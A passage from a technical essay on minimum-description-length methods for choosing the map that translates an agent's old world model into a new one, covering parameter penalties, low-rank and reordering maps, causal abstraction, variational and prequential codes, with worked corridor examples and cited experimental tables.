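Neither penalty depends on the values of the parameters. The mirror map reverses the signs of the position map's weights and changes the constant from 0 to 7. Both maps take 112 bits at the fixed rate, and so does a useless map that sends every state to cell 3. A parameter penalty can help a designer choose between families of maps, such as affine maps and small neural networks. Within one family it adds the same number to every total, so only the corrections determine which map has the lowest total. If there are no pairs, the position map and the mirror map tie, whereas their formulas differed in length by four characters.

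The penalty of half a logarithm per parameter has the same weakness. Urdshals and colleagues point out that, under the conditions where it applies, differences between parameter values appear only in the lower-order terms, which depend on the curvature of the loss. For affine maps whose corrections use a normal distribution of fixed width, even the curvature is the same for every map, because it depends on the recorded new states and not on the weights.

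A designer can make the description length depend on the map by encoding only the non-zero parameters. Alice then has to say how many there are (3 bits) and which ones. The position map has three non-zero parameters out of seven and takes about 56 bits, while the mirror map has four and takes about 72. The average of the position map and the report map, which least squares chooses when the camera has always been right, has six and takes about 102. This encoding therefore corrects one fault of least squares, but it still gives the position map and the report map the same length.

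### A reordering of 4,096 units

For neural networks, the choice of map family can change the number of bits needed to describe a stitching layer by a factor of thousands. Suppose the old and new world models both have states of 4,096 activations, and every number takes 16 bits.

| Map | What Alice sends | Bits | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any affine map | 16,781,312 numbers | 268,500,992 | up to 4,096 |
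| Rotation | 8,386,560 numbers | 134,184,960 | 4,096 |
| Rank-16 map with a constant | 135,168 numbers | 2,162,688 | 16 |
| Reordering of the units | one of 4,096! orders | about 43,250 | 4,096 |

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. Alice can write a matrix of rank 16 as the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, which is why she needs so few numbers to describe it.

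The full affine map takes about 266 million more bits to describe than the rank-16 map, and whether it saves that many bits in corrections depends on the number of pairs. With a million pairs, it must save 266 bits per pair, or 0.065 bits per activation, which requires a squared error about 9% lower. With only 10,000 pairs, the squared error would have to be about 8,000 times smaller.

The last row of the table shows the problem with using rank as the measure of simplicity. Shuffling a layer's units, along with the weights into and out of them, doesn't change the function the network computes. If the new model is the old one with its units shuffled, the right map between them is a reordering, and log₂(4096!) bits are enough to specify it. But a reordering preserves all 4,096 directions, so it has full rank, and a rank penalty is as large for it as for an arbitrary dense matrix. The same is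 true of the identity map, which copies the state unchanged. If the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best rank-16 approximation to either map reproduces only 16/4,096 of their variance, or 0.4%.

Low rank is more reasonable when the utility function depends on only a few directions of the old state. If the utility is a weighted sum of old activations, some rank-one map preserves it exactly. But least squares with a limit on rank keeps the directions in which the old states vary most, so it can discard a feature the utility depends on, such as the diamond, if that feature contributes little variance.

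One remedy is to let Alice choose from a list of map families. With four families on the list, two bits identify the family, and the reordering takes about 43,252 bits in total. The remedy works only for families that the designer thought of. If the signs of some units are also flipped in the new model, 4,096 extra bits would describe the flips, but if the list has no family that includes sign flips, Alice has to use as many bits as a rotation requires. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* points out that codes based on rounding, subspaces or low rank each capture some regularities in a network's weights and miss others.

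### Why the maps still need a restriction

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest argument against allowing any map at all, even though every family excludes some good maps. The paper is about *causal abstraction*, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm.

The method looks for a variable of the algorithm, such as "these two inputs are equal", in the activations of a layer. An *alignment map* converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which should hold the variable. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces those coordinates with their values from a second input, converts all the coordinates back into activations and lets the network finish. The trial succeeds if the output matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement. The share of successful trials is the *interchange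 intervention accuracy*.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect alignment map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough units, in the right order of layers, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
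- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Since the activations identify the input, a sufficiently powerful map can compute the variable from them, store it in its own coordinate, and keep the remaining information in the spare coordinates. Since every output is reachable, the map can also turn the altered coordinates back into activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the input. The team shows that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second condition, if one ignores rounding.

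The theorem does not guarantee that training can find such a map, so the team tested whether it could. In one task, a network receives four short vectors and has to decide whether the first two match and the last two match, or neither pair does. The network had three layers of 16 units and was over 99% accurate. With linear alignment maps (orthogonal matrices), intervention accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that this layer no longer holds usable information about whether each pair matches. With non-linear maps, intervention accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. The most complex non-linear maps still exceeded 80% intervention accuracy on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task.

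The other main task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Each text introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's variable records the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, which begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. Linear maps came close only once the model had finished training.

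A third algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first vector, stayed at about 50% accuracy under all maps. When the team cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the map fitted them with over 99% accuracy, so it probably lacked the capacity to fit more. In the language task, the training and test texts had shared names. When the team tested with new names, even the complex maps failed on the random network, but they remained perfect on the trained one, where linear maps also did reasonably well. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a crucial part in such analyses.

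For a bridge, the theorem means that a good fit under an unrestricted family of maps is no evidence that the new world model represents anything the old one did. If the new state preserves the observation, a powerful map can recover the observation and compute the old state from it. The agent would then still be judging the world through its old model. A test on unfamiliar objects, like the one with new names, would detect a map that has memorised its pairs, but not the report map, which also works for new objects as long as the camera is right.

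A two-part code appears to provide what Sutter and colleagues say is missing, a principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. But using the same number of bits for every parameter can give poor results. In the equality task there were 1.28 million training interventions, and each answer takes one bit without a map. A map that is right 80% of the time saves about 0.28 bits per answer, or 356,000 bits in total. At 16 bits per parameter, such a map shortens the total code if it has fewer than about 22,000 parameters, which is enough for a small network acting on 16 units. An alignment with a random network could therefore easily pass this test. In the language task there were a million interventions with two possible answers, so a perfect map saves at most a million bits. The 410-million-parameter model has 1,024 activations per token, and an orthogonal matrix of that width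 has 523,776 free parameters, which take 8.4 million bits to encode. The linear map on the trained model would therefore fail the test, even though it is more believable than the alignment with a random network.

Restricting the family to linear maps does not remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear alignment maps find features that only imitate the target variable, by linking parts of the network that have no causal connection with that variable. It also finds that more expressive maps make such spurious results more likely. In one test, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding a spurious feature does not prove that the real one is absent, since the network may store it non-linearly. The paper recommends expressive maps on demanding tasks when simple ones fail.

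*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment between two causal models is not unique, and narrows the family further by requiring linear maps that never lengthen a vector. A reordering meets this requirement because it leaves all lengths unchanged. In the corridor, whether a map meets it would depend on the units of measurement, and the requirement could not separate the position map from the mirror map, because their weights differ only in sign.

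### What counts as linear

Whether a map is linear depends on how the two models encode their states. There are 40,320 ways to match eight new cells with eight old ones. If the new model stores the position in three bits, as in the corridor, only 48 of these matchings are affine, including the position map and the mirror map. If it has one unit per cell and only the current cell's unit is on, all 40,320 are linear, so requiring a linear map excludes none of them.

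The best-known example is a network trained on games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that the network represents the state of the board, which non-linear probes read well but linear probes read poorly. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes do work if they are trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white.

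A little algebra explains the difference. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let c be +1 for black and −1 for white. Then

c = m · t

No affine function of m and t equals their product. An affine function's values at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same sum as its values at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but the product's values sum to 2 for the first pair and −2 for the second. If all four cases are equally common, the best affine map always outputs zero, which gives no information about the colour.

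Suppose an old world model of a board game stores each piece's colour, and a new one stores whether the piece is "mine" or "yours". No single affine map can translate the board from one to the other, although the correct rule needs only one multiplication per square. This failure does not mean that the new model has lost the colours. A general neural network could express the rule, but it would use thousands of parameters for something that fits on one line. Two affine maps, one for each player's turns, would also work, with twice as many parameters as one.

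Later work has not settled how common such cases are. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites the Othello result together with Nanda and colleagues' response, and describes small recurrent networks that represent symbol sequences in clearly non-linear ways. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, but it mentions features that need several dimensions. Sutter and colleagues are less confident in linearity, and cite the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, as a non-linear feature. The disagreement is partly about what counts as non-linear. An affine map can map one circle of days onto another, but it cannot convert each day's position on the circle into a number from 1 to 7.

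### Rounding and random subspaces

A designer can also keep the affine family and encode its weights in fewer bits. Rounding (or *quantisation*) restricts each weight to one of a small number of levels, q, so each weight takes log₂ q bits. The designer reduces q until any further reduction would make the fit unacceptably worse, then counts the bits needed for all the weights.

Counting bits after rounding the entries reflects the simplicity of a reordering far better than rank does. Every entry of its matrix is 0 or 1, so one bit per entry is enough, about 16.8 million in total. Only one entry in 4,096 is a 1, and a code that uses this fact needs about 55,000 bits, not far above the ideal 43,250. But rounding does little to shorten the description of a rotation, whose entries usually take many different values.

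Another method avoids sending most of the weights. Alice and Bob use a shared seed to generate the same k random directions in weight space, and Alice sends only k numbers, one for how far to move in each direction from an agreed starting point. Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Aghajanyan and colleagues, in which 200 such numbers were enough to fine-tune a language model with 335 million parameters to 90% of its full performance. At 16 bits each, those numbers take 3,200 bits.

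Such a small subspace works only if many different weight settings solve the problem, so that a random subspace is likely to pass near one of them. Task-loss matching may meet this condition, because the later layers of the old model are insensitive to many differences in their input. Direct matching does not, because only one matrix gives the best fit when there are enough varied pairs. If the new activations are uncorrelated and vary equally, 200 random directions out of 16.8 million capture about 0.001% of that matrix. A short code in a random subspace is therefore more likely to indicate that many maps solve the task than that the map is simple.

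### Effective dimension

*Singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how much freedom a problem leaves to the weights. Urdshals and colleagues use it to extend the half-logarithm rule to models that break the rule's conditions. They consider all the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and ask how the volume of this set shrinks as ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

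The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. If every parameter matters independently, the set is an ellipsoid and λ = d/2. If some changes to the parameters have no effect, the set is larger and λ is smaller, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters. The team proves that a two-part code exists whose length exceeds the ideal by

λ log n − (m−1) log log n

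plus a term that stays bounded. The ideal here is the code that uses the true distribution of the data. Distributions that occupy a large volume of parameter space get short descriptions, because Alice can specify them with less precision. The theorem still assumes independent data and a model that contains the true distribution.

In the corridor, the pairs determine four of the seven parameters while the camera is right, so the learning coefficient is 2 instead of 3.5, and the map takes about 20 bits after 1,000 pairs instead of 35. The rank-16 map between the large models also has redundant parameters, because Alice can multiply one of its two factors by any invertible 16 × 16 matrix and the other by the inverse without changing the product. This lowers the effective count by 256 from 135,168, and a map of lower rank within the same family has an even smaller coefficient.

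So the coefficient can distinguish two maps in one family, which a parameter count cannot do, but only if the family has this kind of redundancy. For a full affine map trained by direct matching on sufficiently varied pairs, all the parameters matter, and λ is d/2 whether the map is a reordering, a rotation or a map of rank one. The position map and the mirror map also have the same λ. A rank-16 map has an effective dimension of almost 17 million when written as a full matrix, but about 135,000 when written as a product.

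The preferred map can also change as data accumulate. Suppose one map has a coefficient 50 lower than another but needs 0.01 more bits of corrections per pair. It has the shorter code up to about 80,000 pairs, after which the more complex map's code is shorter. Urdshals and colleagues describe such reversals as phase transitions.

For large networks, nobody can calculate the coefficient exactly. The usual estimate samples weights near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss, and measures how much the loss rises on average. Urdshals and colleagues compared this estimate with actual compressibility in Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5, or about 0.7 bits per token. This number increased with the estimated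 coefficient, and straight lines fitted the relation with an R² of at least 0.98. (Their formula predicts a straight line for the bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of levels. The paper describes the result both ways.)

The fit is less impressive than it looks in the figure, because the team left some checkpoints out of the fitted lines and both quantities mostly rise during training. Anything that grows steadily during training would also correlate with compressibility. When the team reduced the rank of the weight matrices instead of rounding the weights, the relation was looser, and in the largest model it levelled off late in training. Adding random noise proportional to each weight gave roughly the expected pattern, while noise of a fixed size gave a less clear one. The results for removing attention heads were too irregular to compare.

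The absolute values cannot be used as description lengths. The estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. With a coefficient of 500 and a billion data points, the formula would give about 15,000 bits, or less than two kilobytes, for an entire language model. Urdshals and colleagues call the values unrealistic and report that they change with the sampling settings, so they compare only checkpoints of a single model under identical settings.

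The same limit would apply to stitching layers. The estimate might help rank two low-rank maps of the same shape, trained against the same old model, if their coefficients differ clearly. There is no basis yet for using it to compare an affine map with a non-linear one, or for adding it to the bits of the corrections as if both were in the same units.

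## Variational code lengths

Rounding the weights of a stitching layer usually gives them all the same precision, although the data may determine some weights to several decimal places and leave others unconstrained. A variational code learns a separate precision for each weight during training by replacing the weight with a probability distribution. The distribution is narrow if a small change in the weight would spoil the fit and wide if the weight hardly matters.

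Alice and Bob first agree on a *prior* α, a distribution over possible weights that does not depend on the data. Alice then fits a second distribution β, the *posterior*, which concentrates on weights that work well for the recorded pairs. With θ standing for all the weights together, the code length is

L = KL(β ‖ α) + E[ −log₂ p(old states | new states, θ) ]

where E is the average over weights drawn from β. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the number of bits for the map, and the average is the number of bits for the corrections. Training looks for the β that makes the sum as small as possible.

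### How Alice gets bits back

The divergence is the length of an actual message only if Alice uses a trick called *bits-back coding*. Suppose a weight can take 1,024 values, all equally likely under the prior, and 64 neighbouring values fit the data equally well. Sending any one of them takes 10 bits. Any of the 64 will do, so Alice's choice can carry part of another message she wants to send.

1. Alice takes 6 bits of the other message and uses them to pick one of the 64 values.
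2. She sends this value, which takes 10 bits, and then the corrections for a map with this value.
3. Bob decodes the value and the old states. He now has all the data that Alice had, so he repeats her fitting procedure and finds the same 64 values.
4. He looks up which of the 64 she sent and reads off the 6 bits.

The weight's net code length is 10 − 6 = 4 bits. On a grid twice as fine, Alice would use 11 bits and get 7 back, which is still a net 4 bits. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a rounding precision in advance.

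In general, Alice uses −log₂ α(θ) bits to send θ and recovers −log₂ β(θ) bits. Both counts also include a term for the grid spacing, which cancels when they are subtracted. The net code length is log₂ [β(θ)/α(θ)], and its average over θ drawn from β is KL(β ‖ α). *Variational Hyper-Encoding Networks* (2020) describes the same exchange for a network that generates other networks.

*Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017) traces the argument to work by Wallace in 1990 and by Hinton and van Camp in 1993. It adds that the scheme is often impractical for sending real messages. A designer can still use it to compare maps, because that requires only the code lengths.

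More seriously, Bob can repeat the fitting only after he has decoded the old states. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) points out that he can recover the random bits used to choose the weights only if Alice sends both the weights and the training targets. Without paired data there are no targets to send, so bits-back coding does not justify using the divergence as the length of a map. The difference in divergence between two maps may still be meaningful, because if their posteriors are equally wide, the number of recovered bits is the same for both and cancels.

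### Pricing a stitching layer

The simplest version uses normal distributions throughout. If the prior for a weight has mean 0 and standard deviation s, and the posterior has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the weight costs

ln(s/σ) + (μ² + σ²)/(2s²) − ½

in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. The first term is for precision, and halving σ adds one bit. The μ² term is for distance from zero. With s = 4, a weight of 4 that has to be right to within about 0.1 costs 5.3 bits.

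A weight that the data don't constrain adds nothing to the variational code length. Suppose a unit of the new model was silent in every recorded pair. The weights on this unit never affect the fit, so their best posterior is the prior, and the divergence is zero. In a stitching layer between two models with 4,096 activations each, 4,096 weights depend on that unit. Counting parameters at 16 bits each would add 65,536 bits for these weights.

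For direct matching with a normal prior and normally distributed corrections, the best posterior is a normal distribution with a known formula, so the designer can compute it exactly. All output units share one covariance matrix of 4,097 × 4,097 numbers, which fits in an ordinary computer's memory. Task-loss matching has no such formula, so the designer has to draw random weights from β, run the stitched network with them and improve β by gradient descent.

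Most implementations also treat the weights as independent of one another, which can hide an ambiguity. In the corridor, while the camera is right, the pairs fix the sum of the weights on b2 and c2 but not their difference. A posterior that allows correlations can represent this, so it needs bits only for the sum. With independent posteriors, both weights must be precise. With 1,000 pairs, half of them with b2 on, and corrections coded with a standard deviation of 1, this adds about 6 bits for each such pair of weights.

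The false confidence of the independent posteriors matters more than the extra bits. Under both versions, the average map is an even blend of the position map and the report map, which is also the least-squares solution. If the agent stands in cell 0 and the camera reports 7, both versions give 3.5 on average. The correlated posterior gives this prediction a standard deviation of about 4.9, more than half the corridor, so the designer can see that the data do not settle how to translate this state. With independent posteriors, the standard deviation is only about 0.08.

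A normal prior gives the blend a shorter code than either of the maps it mixes. The squared weights of the position map add up to 21 and those of the blend to 10.5, so the blend's code is about half a bit shorter. *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (2017) uses priors that favour weights at or near zero and prune whole units that aren't needed for the predictions. A prior of this kind would instead favour the position map and the report map, which use three bits each, over the blend, which uses six, but it would not separate the position map from the report map.

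### The mirror map and the choice of coordinates

The variational code does separate the position map from the mirror map when there are no pairs, but for a poor reason. By symmetry, the two maps fit equally well and their posteriors have equal variances. Their weights differ only in sign, so the squares are the same and only the constants, 0 and 7, matter. With a prior standard deviation of 4, the difference in length is

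7² / (2 · 4²) = 49/32 ≈ 1.53 nats ≈ 2.2 bits

This gives odds of about 4.6 to 1 in favour of the position map. These odds depend entirely on how someone happened to number the cells and store the bits, as the following table shows.

| How the models store the position | Constant, position map | Constant, mirror map | Shorter map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells 0 to 7 | 0 | 7 | position, by 2.2 bits |
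| Cells 1 to 8 | 1 | 8 | position, by 2.8 bits |
| Cells −3.5 to 3.5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | tie |
| Cells 0 to 7, new model's bits inverted | 7 | 0 | mirror, by 2.2 bits |

All four rows describe the same corridor and the same two models. If the designer first subtracts the average from every activation, as people often do before fitting a linear map, the constants disappear and the two maps tie.

The size of the preference is just as arbitrary. The 2.2 bits become 35 if the prior standard deviation is 1, and 0.14 if it is 16. If the old model measured position in units one tenth as large, all its numbers would be ten times as large and the gap would be 221 bits. Units are arbitrary in many neural networks too, because a designer can often multiply an activation by ten and divide the weights applied to it by ten without changing what the network computes.

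Alice can reduce the dependence on units by fitting the prior's width to the weights and sending that width first. In the corridor, if all seven parameters share one width and the posteriors are narrow, the gap becomes about 6 bits whatever the units. The result still depends on the choice of zero point. With the numbering from −3.5 to 3.5, the maps still tie, and with inverted bits, the mirror map still wins.

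### How loose the bound is for trained networks

Even with fixed coordinates and a fixed prior, the variational length is only an upper bound on the length of the exact *Bayesian code*, which averages the probability of the data over the prior on weights. The variational code is longer by the divergence between β and the true posterior, so optimizing β poorly or restricting it to too simple a form lengthens the code.

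In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) measured how much this matters for image classifiers. Alice sends Bob the labels for images he already has. MNIST contains 60,000 training pictures of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 small photographs. The table gives the code lengths in kilobits, including the model, with test accuracy in brackets.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
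|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no model | 199 (10%) | 166 (10%) |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 (98.4%) | over 428,000 (92.9%) |
| Two-part, pruned and rounded weights | over 400 (98.4%) | over 14,000 (93.3%) |
| Two-part, random subspace | over 9.28 (90%) | over 92.8 (70%) |
| Variational | 22.2 (98.2%) | 89.0 (66.5%) |
| Prequential | 4.10 (99.5%) | 45.3 (93.3%) |

The two-part rows count only the weights, so the full codes would be longer. For the variational code on MNIST, the paper's text gives 24.1 kilobits, while the table gives 22.2. The text also gives lower accuracies than the table for both data sets. The prequential code, which predicts each block of labels with a network trained on the earlier blocks, was about a fifth as long as the variational code on MNIST and about half as long on CIFAR-10. This surprised Blier and Ollivier, because variational training explicitly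 minimises the variational code length, whereas prequential coding uses ordinary training. The networks with the shortest variational codes were small and comparatively inaccurate.

The variational code passed one useful test because it gave no compression when there was nothing to learn. When Blier and Ollivier replaced the MNIST labels with random ones, the total code length rose to that of the uniform code and the divergence fell to zero. With the true labels, about half of the total was information in the weights.

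These 2018 results come from networks that are small by current standards, but they show how large the slack can be. On CIFAR-10, the variational code was at least 43,700 bits longer than necessary, about 20,000 times the 2.2 bits that separate the position map from the mirror map. Much of this slack would probably cancel between two bridges of the same shape, trained in the same way, but the two amounts would have to agree to within about one part in 20,000 to preserve a 2.2-bit difference.

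Blier and Ollivier suggested three possible reasons for the gap but left the question open: training may find a poor β, independent normal distributions may match the true posterior poorly, or the Bayesian code may itself be longer than the prequential one. They did not expect the prior to be a key factor, since normal priors of various widths gave similar results. For an affine stitching layer with direct matching, the exact formula removes the first two problems, so these figures are probably too pessimistic for that case.

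The comparison gave the opposite result for small probes, which are closer to stitching layers than deep classifiers are. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the frozen activations of ELMo, an early language model. The data were 950,028 words with 45 possible tags. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary received a random tag, which the probe could only memorise. The table gives code lengths in kilobits.

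| ELMo layer | Real tags, accuracy | Variational | Prequential | Random tags, accuracy | Variational | Prequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 163 | 173 | 96.3% | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 85 | 96 | 91.9% | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 103 | 115 | 89.4% | 612 | 717 |

Here the variational code was 6% to 15% shorter than the prequential code in every case, and both gave the same ranking of layers and tasks. In layer 0 the probes were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but both codes were much longer for the random tags because the probe had to store them. A bridge that memorises its pairs would probably also combine high accuracy with a long code. But the two codes differed by at least 10 kilobits on every row, so their agreement supports only rankings with large gaps.

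The published use of variational code lengths closest to choosing between two maps is in inferring cause and effect. In *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression*, Tran, Duong and colleagues (2025) use paired measurements of X and Y to infer which causes the other. They fit a neural network in each direction, then compare the total variational code length for X followed by Y given X with the total for Y followed by X given Y. They take the shorter total to indicate the causal direction. Their method outperformed related methods on most of the benchmarks they tried.

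This is evidence that a difference between two variational lengths can point to the right map. But Tran and colleagues postulate that the true causal direction has the shorter description, and they assume that no hidden third factor influences both variables. There is no comparable postulate that the intended bridge is the shortest one.

### A code that is optimal in the limit

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Peter Shaw and colleagues ask whether a variational code can have the same kind of guarantee as Kolmogorov complexity. A normal prior gives shorter codes to small weights, but a network can follow a simple rule without having small weights. They want a code for Transformers that can become shorter by using any regularity a program could express.

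They consider a family of codes, one for each limit R on computing time and memory. The family is *asymptotically optimal* if, for any inputs X and labels Y, the shortest total under each code is at most

min over f of [ K_R(f) − log₂ p(Y | X, f) ] + a constant

K_R(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes the function f within the limits. The constant is the same for all data. As the limits rise, the bound falls towards the ideal two-part length, up to a constant.

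Shaw and colleagues prove that such families exist by building a Transformer that imitates a universal machine. The Transformer stores each bit of a program z as one weight in a list of extra tokens placed before the input, and most of the remaining weights act as an interpreter that runs the program. The program's weights add |z| bits to the code length, where |z| is the length of the program. The interpreter never reads the weights after the program's end, so their posterior can equal the prior and they add nothing. The interpreter adds a fixed number of bits, however many layers it has, because the layers share weights.

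This construction needs a prior with more than one peak. Suppose Bob reads a single bit from the sign of a weight. If the prior is a normal distribution around zero and the posterior's mean is r of its own standard deviations from zero, the code length is at least ½ log₂(1 + r²) bits. For Bob to read the bit correctly 99.9% of the time, r must be 3, which takes 1.7 bits, and greater reliability takes more. A prior with two narrow peaks, at −1 and +1, encodes the bit almost without error in exactly 1 bit. Shaw and colleagues therefore use a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted sum of several normal distributions, and adjust the peaks during training. They prove that this more practical version can also be asymptotically optimal.

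The mixture prior could greatly shorten the code for a bridge. Suppose the correct map is again a reordering of 4,096 units, and every entry of its matrix must be accurate to within about 0.001. Encoding the matrix takes about 67 million bits with a single normal prior, even one whose width fits the weights, but only about 55,000 bits with a mixture that has narrow peaks at 0 and 1.

However, the theorem applies only to Transformers with discrete outputs and enough layers to run the program. An affine stitching layer cannot run programs, so the map between the models would have to be a Transformer for the guarantee to apply. The additive constant includes the interpreter and could easily be larger than the difference in length between two short maps. The theorem also bounds only the shortest total code length that exists, so it doesn't ensure that the code ranks two given maps as their ideal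 lengths would, or that training will find the shortest one.

### A short solution that training does not find

Shaw and colleagues tested whether training can find a short solution to parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They trained small Transformers with 42 layers on 100,000 strings of up to 20 symbols and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. They also built a solution by hand, using a compiler to turn a simple program into weights. The program moves along the string one symbol per layer and flips a stored bit whenever it reaches a 1. Having this solution makes it possible to tell whether a failure comes from the objective or the optimiser.

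| Starting weights and objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the labels | Accuracy, training strings | Accuracy, longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ordinary training | not measured | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random, variational | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Hand-built, variational | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built solution clearly scores better on the objective, and it also works on the longer strings. Training from random weights produced a code more than 3,000 times as long, which is 28 times the 100,000 bits needed to send the 100,000 labels without any model. Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent reduced the bits for the weights to 2.4 million, but the labels took 158,000 bits and accuracy on longer strings fell to 49.6%.

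To find out why, the team studied a much smaller network that had to copy four bits. A hand-built solution took 98.7 bits in total, while the best of five training settings reached 337 bits. The prior in the hand-built solution had separate narrow peaks, but during training it had collapsed into a single broad peak. This removes the advantage of a mixture, much as if the code length of the reordering had risen from 55,000 bits back towards 67 million.

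Shaw and colleagues call this collapse "one potential culprit". They observed it only in the copying network, so it may not explain the failure on parity. Initialization may be another cause, because the parity network fitted the data only if training began with narrow posteriors, which make every weight take many bits to encode from the outset. The experiment also used much smaller models and simpler data than those for which the asymptotic theory is meant.

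Later work has strengthened the theory more than it has improved training. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers Transformers that apply the same block repeatedly and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step. The smallest total weight such a network needs to compute a function f, measured in steps, approaches K(f)/log₂ K(f) as K(f) grows. A function with a complexity of a million bits would need about 50,000 weights of one step each. Dividing by the logarithm makes sense because the position of each non-zero weight also carries information.

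This suggests that *weight decay*, the standard practice of pulling weights towards zero during training, could measure simplicity nearly as well as the ideal code, if its strength is right and training finds the best possible network. Musat's result covers only that best network, and his preliminary analysis suggests that whole distributions over weights, such as those in a variational code with a normal prior, probably don't match the ideal. The result also holds only as complexity grows without limit, so it is little help for maps as short as those in the corridor.

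Shaw and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Abudy and colleagues in which recurrent networks began training from perfect solutions to algorithmic tasks. Penalties on weight size pushed the networks away from these solutions, but a code that measures each weight by its length when written as a fraction did not. That code would suit the corridor's small whole numbers, but gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. No published method appears to train a Transformer from random weights to a code length close to that of the hand-built parity solution.

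## Prequential code lengths

On the parity task, variational training produced a description of the weights over 3,000 times longer than necessary. A prequential code needs no description of the weights, because Alice and Bob both learn the map as she sends the data. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed this approach in 1984, and its name combines "predictive" and "sequential".

### Coding the pairs in blocks

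Before sending anything, Alice and Bob agree on a family of maps, a training procedure (including its starting weights and random seed), and how to divide the recorded pairs into blocks. Bob already has all the new states. The procedure for a bridge is as follows.

1. Alice sends the old states of the first block with a code that needs no training. In the corridor, a uniform code takes 3 bits per state.
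2. Both fit the map to the first block.
3. Alice encodes the old states of the second block with the fitted map's predictions, and Bob decodes them.
4. Both refit the map to everything sent so far, and Alice encodes the next block. They repeat this until no pairs are left.

The code length is the sum over all blocks:

L_preq = Σₜ −log₂ p(old states in block t | new states in block t, map fitted to blocks 1 … t−1)

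The map must assign a probability to every possible old state. For real-valued activations, the designer can round the old states to a fixed grid and place a normal distribution around the map's output, with a width estimated from the earlier blocks. The grid spacing adds the same number of bits to every candidate map's code length.

Suppose each block in the corridor is a single pair and the camera is always right. With a learner that fits an affine map, Alice uses 3 bits for each old state that the earlier pairs don't determine. This happens exactly four times, whatever the order of the pairs, because the map has four quantities to fix (three sums of weights and the constant), so the total is 12 bits. A learner that fills in a table needs 3 bits for each of the eight cells, or 24 bits. (Both figures ignore the small probability that a learner should reserve for outcomes it doesn't predict,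 since a single error made with full confidence would take infinitely many bits.) These totals are far below the 96 bits of the position map's formula because they don't include a description of the family of maps, which Alice and Bob agree on in advance.

A large first block can hide such differences. If it has 100 pairs and includes every cell, both learners use 300 bits to encode it and none afterwards. Studies therefore start with small blocks. Voita and Titov began with 0.1% of their data and roughly doubled the amount sent at each step, while Yang and colleagues used up to 40 blocks of increasing size.

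The order of the pairs can affect the code length too. If the agent spends the first 100 pairs in the left half of the corridor and the next 100 in the right half, the second block takes another 300 bits, because b2 and c2 were always 0 in the first block. Alice and Bob can avoid this by shuffling the pairs with a shared seed.

### Regret and the length of the map

After the last block, Bob can train once more on all the pairs and obtain the final map without any further message. The code has then given him both the old states and the map. If he had known the final map from the start, he would have needed only its corrections. The *regret* is the difference:

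R = L_preq − L_final, where L_final = −log₂ p(all old states | new states, final map)

The regret is the number of extra bits Alice sends because Bob has to learn the map along the way, so Blier and Ollivier and later researchers interpret it as the length of the map. On a plot of bits per pair against the number of pairs sent, the regret is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at the final map's bits per pair.

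This example uses invented figures to compare two candidates on four blocks of 100 pairs. Candidate A takes 3.0, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per pair in the blocks, and its final map takes 0.1 bits per pair on all the data. Candidate B takes 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and its final map takes 0.5.

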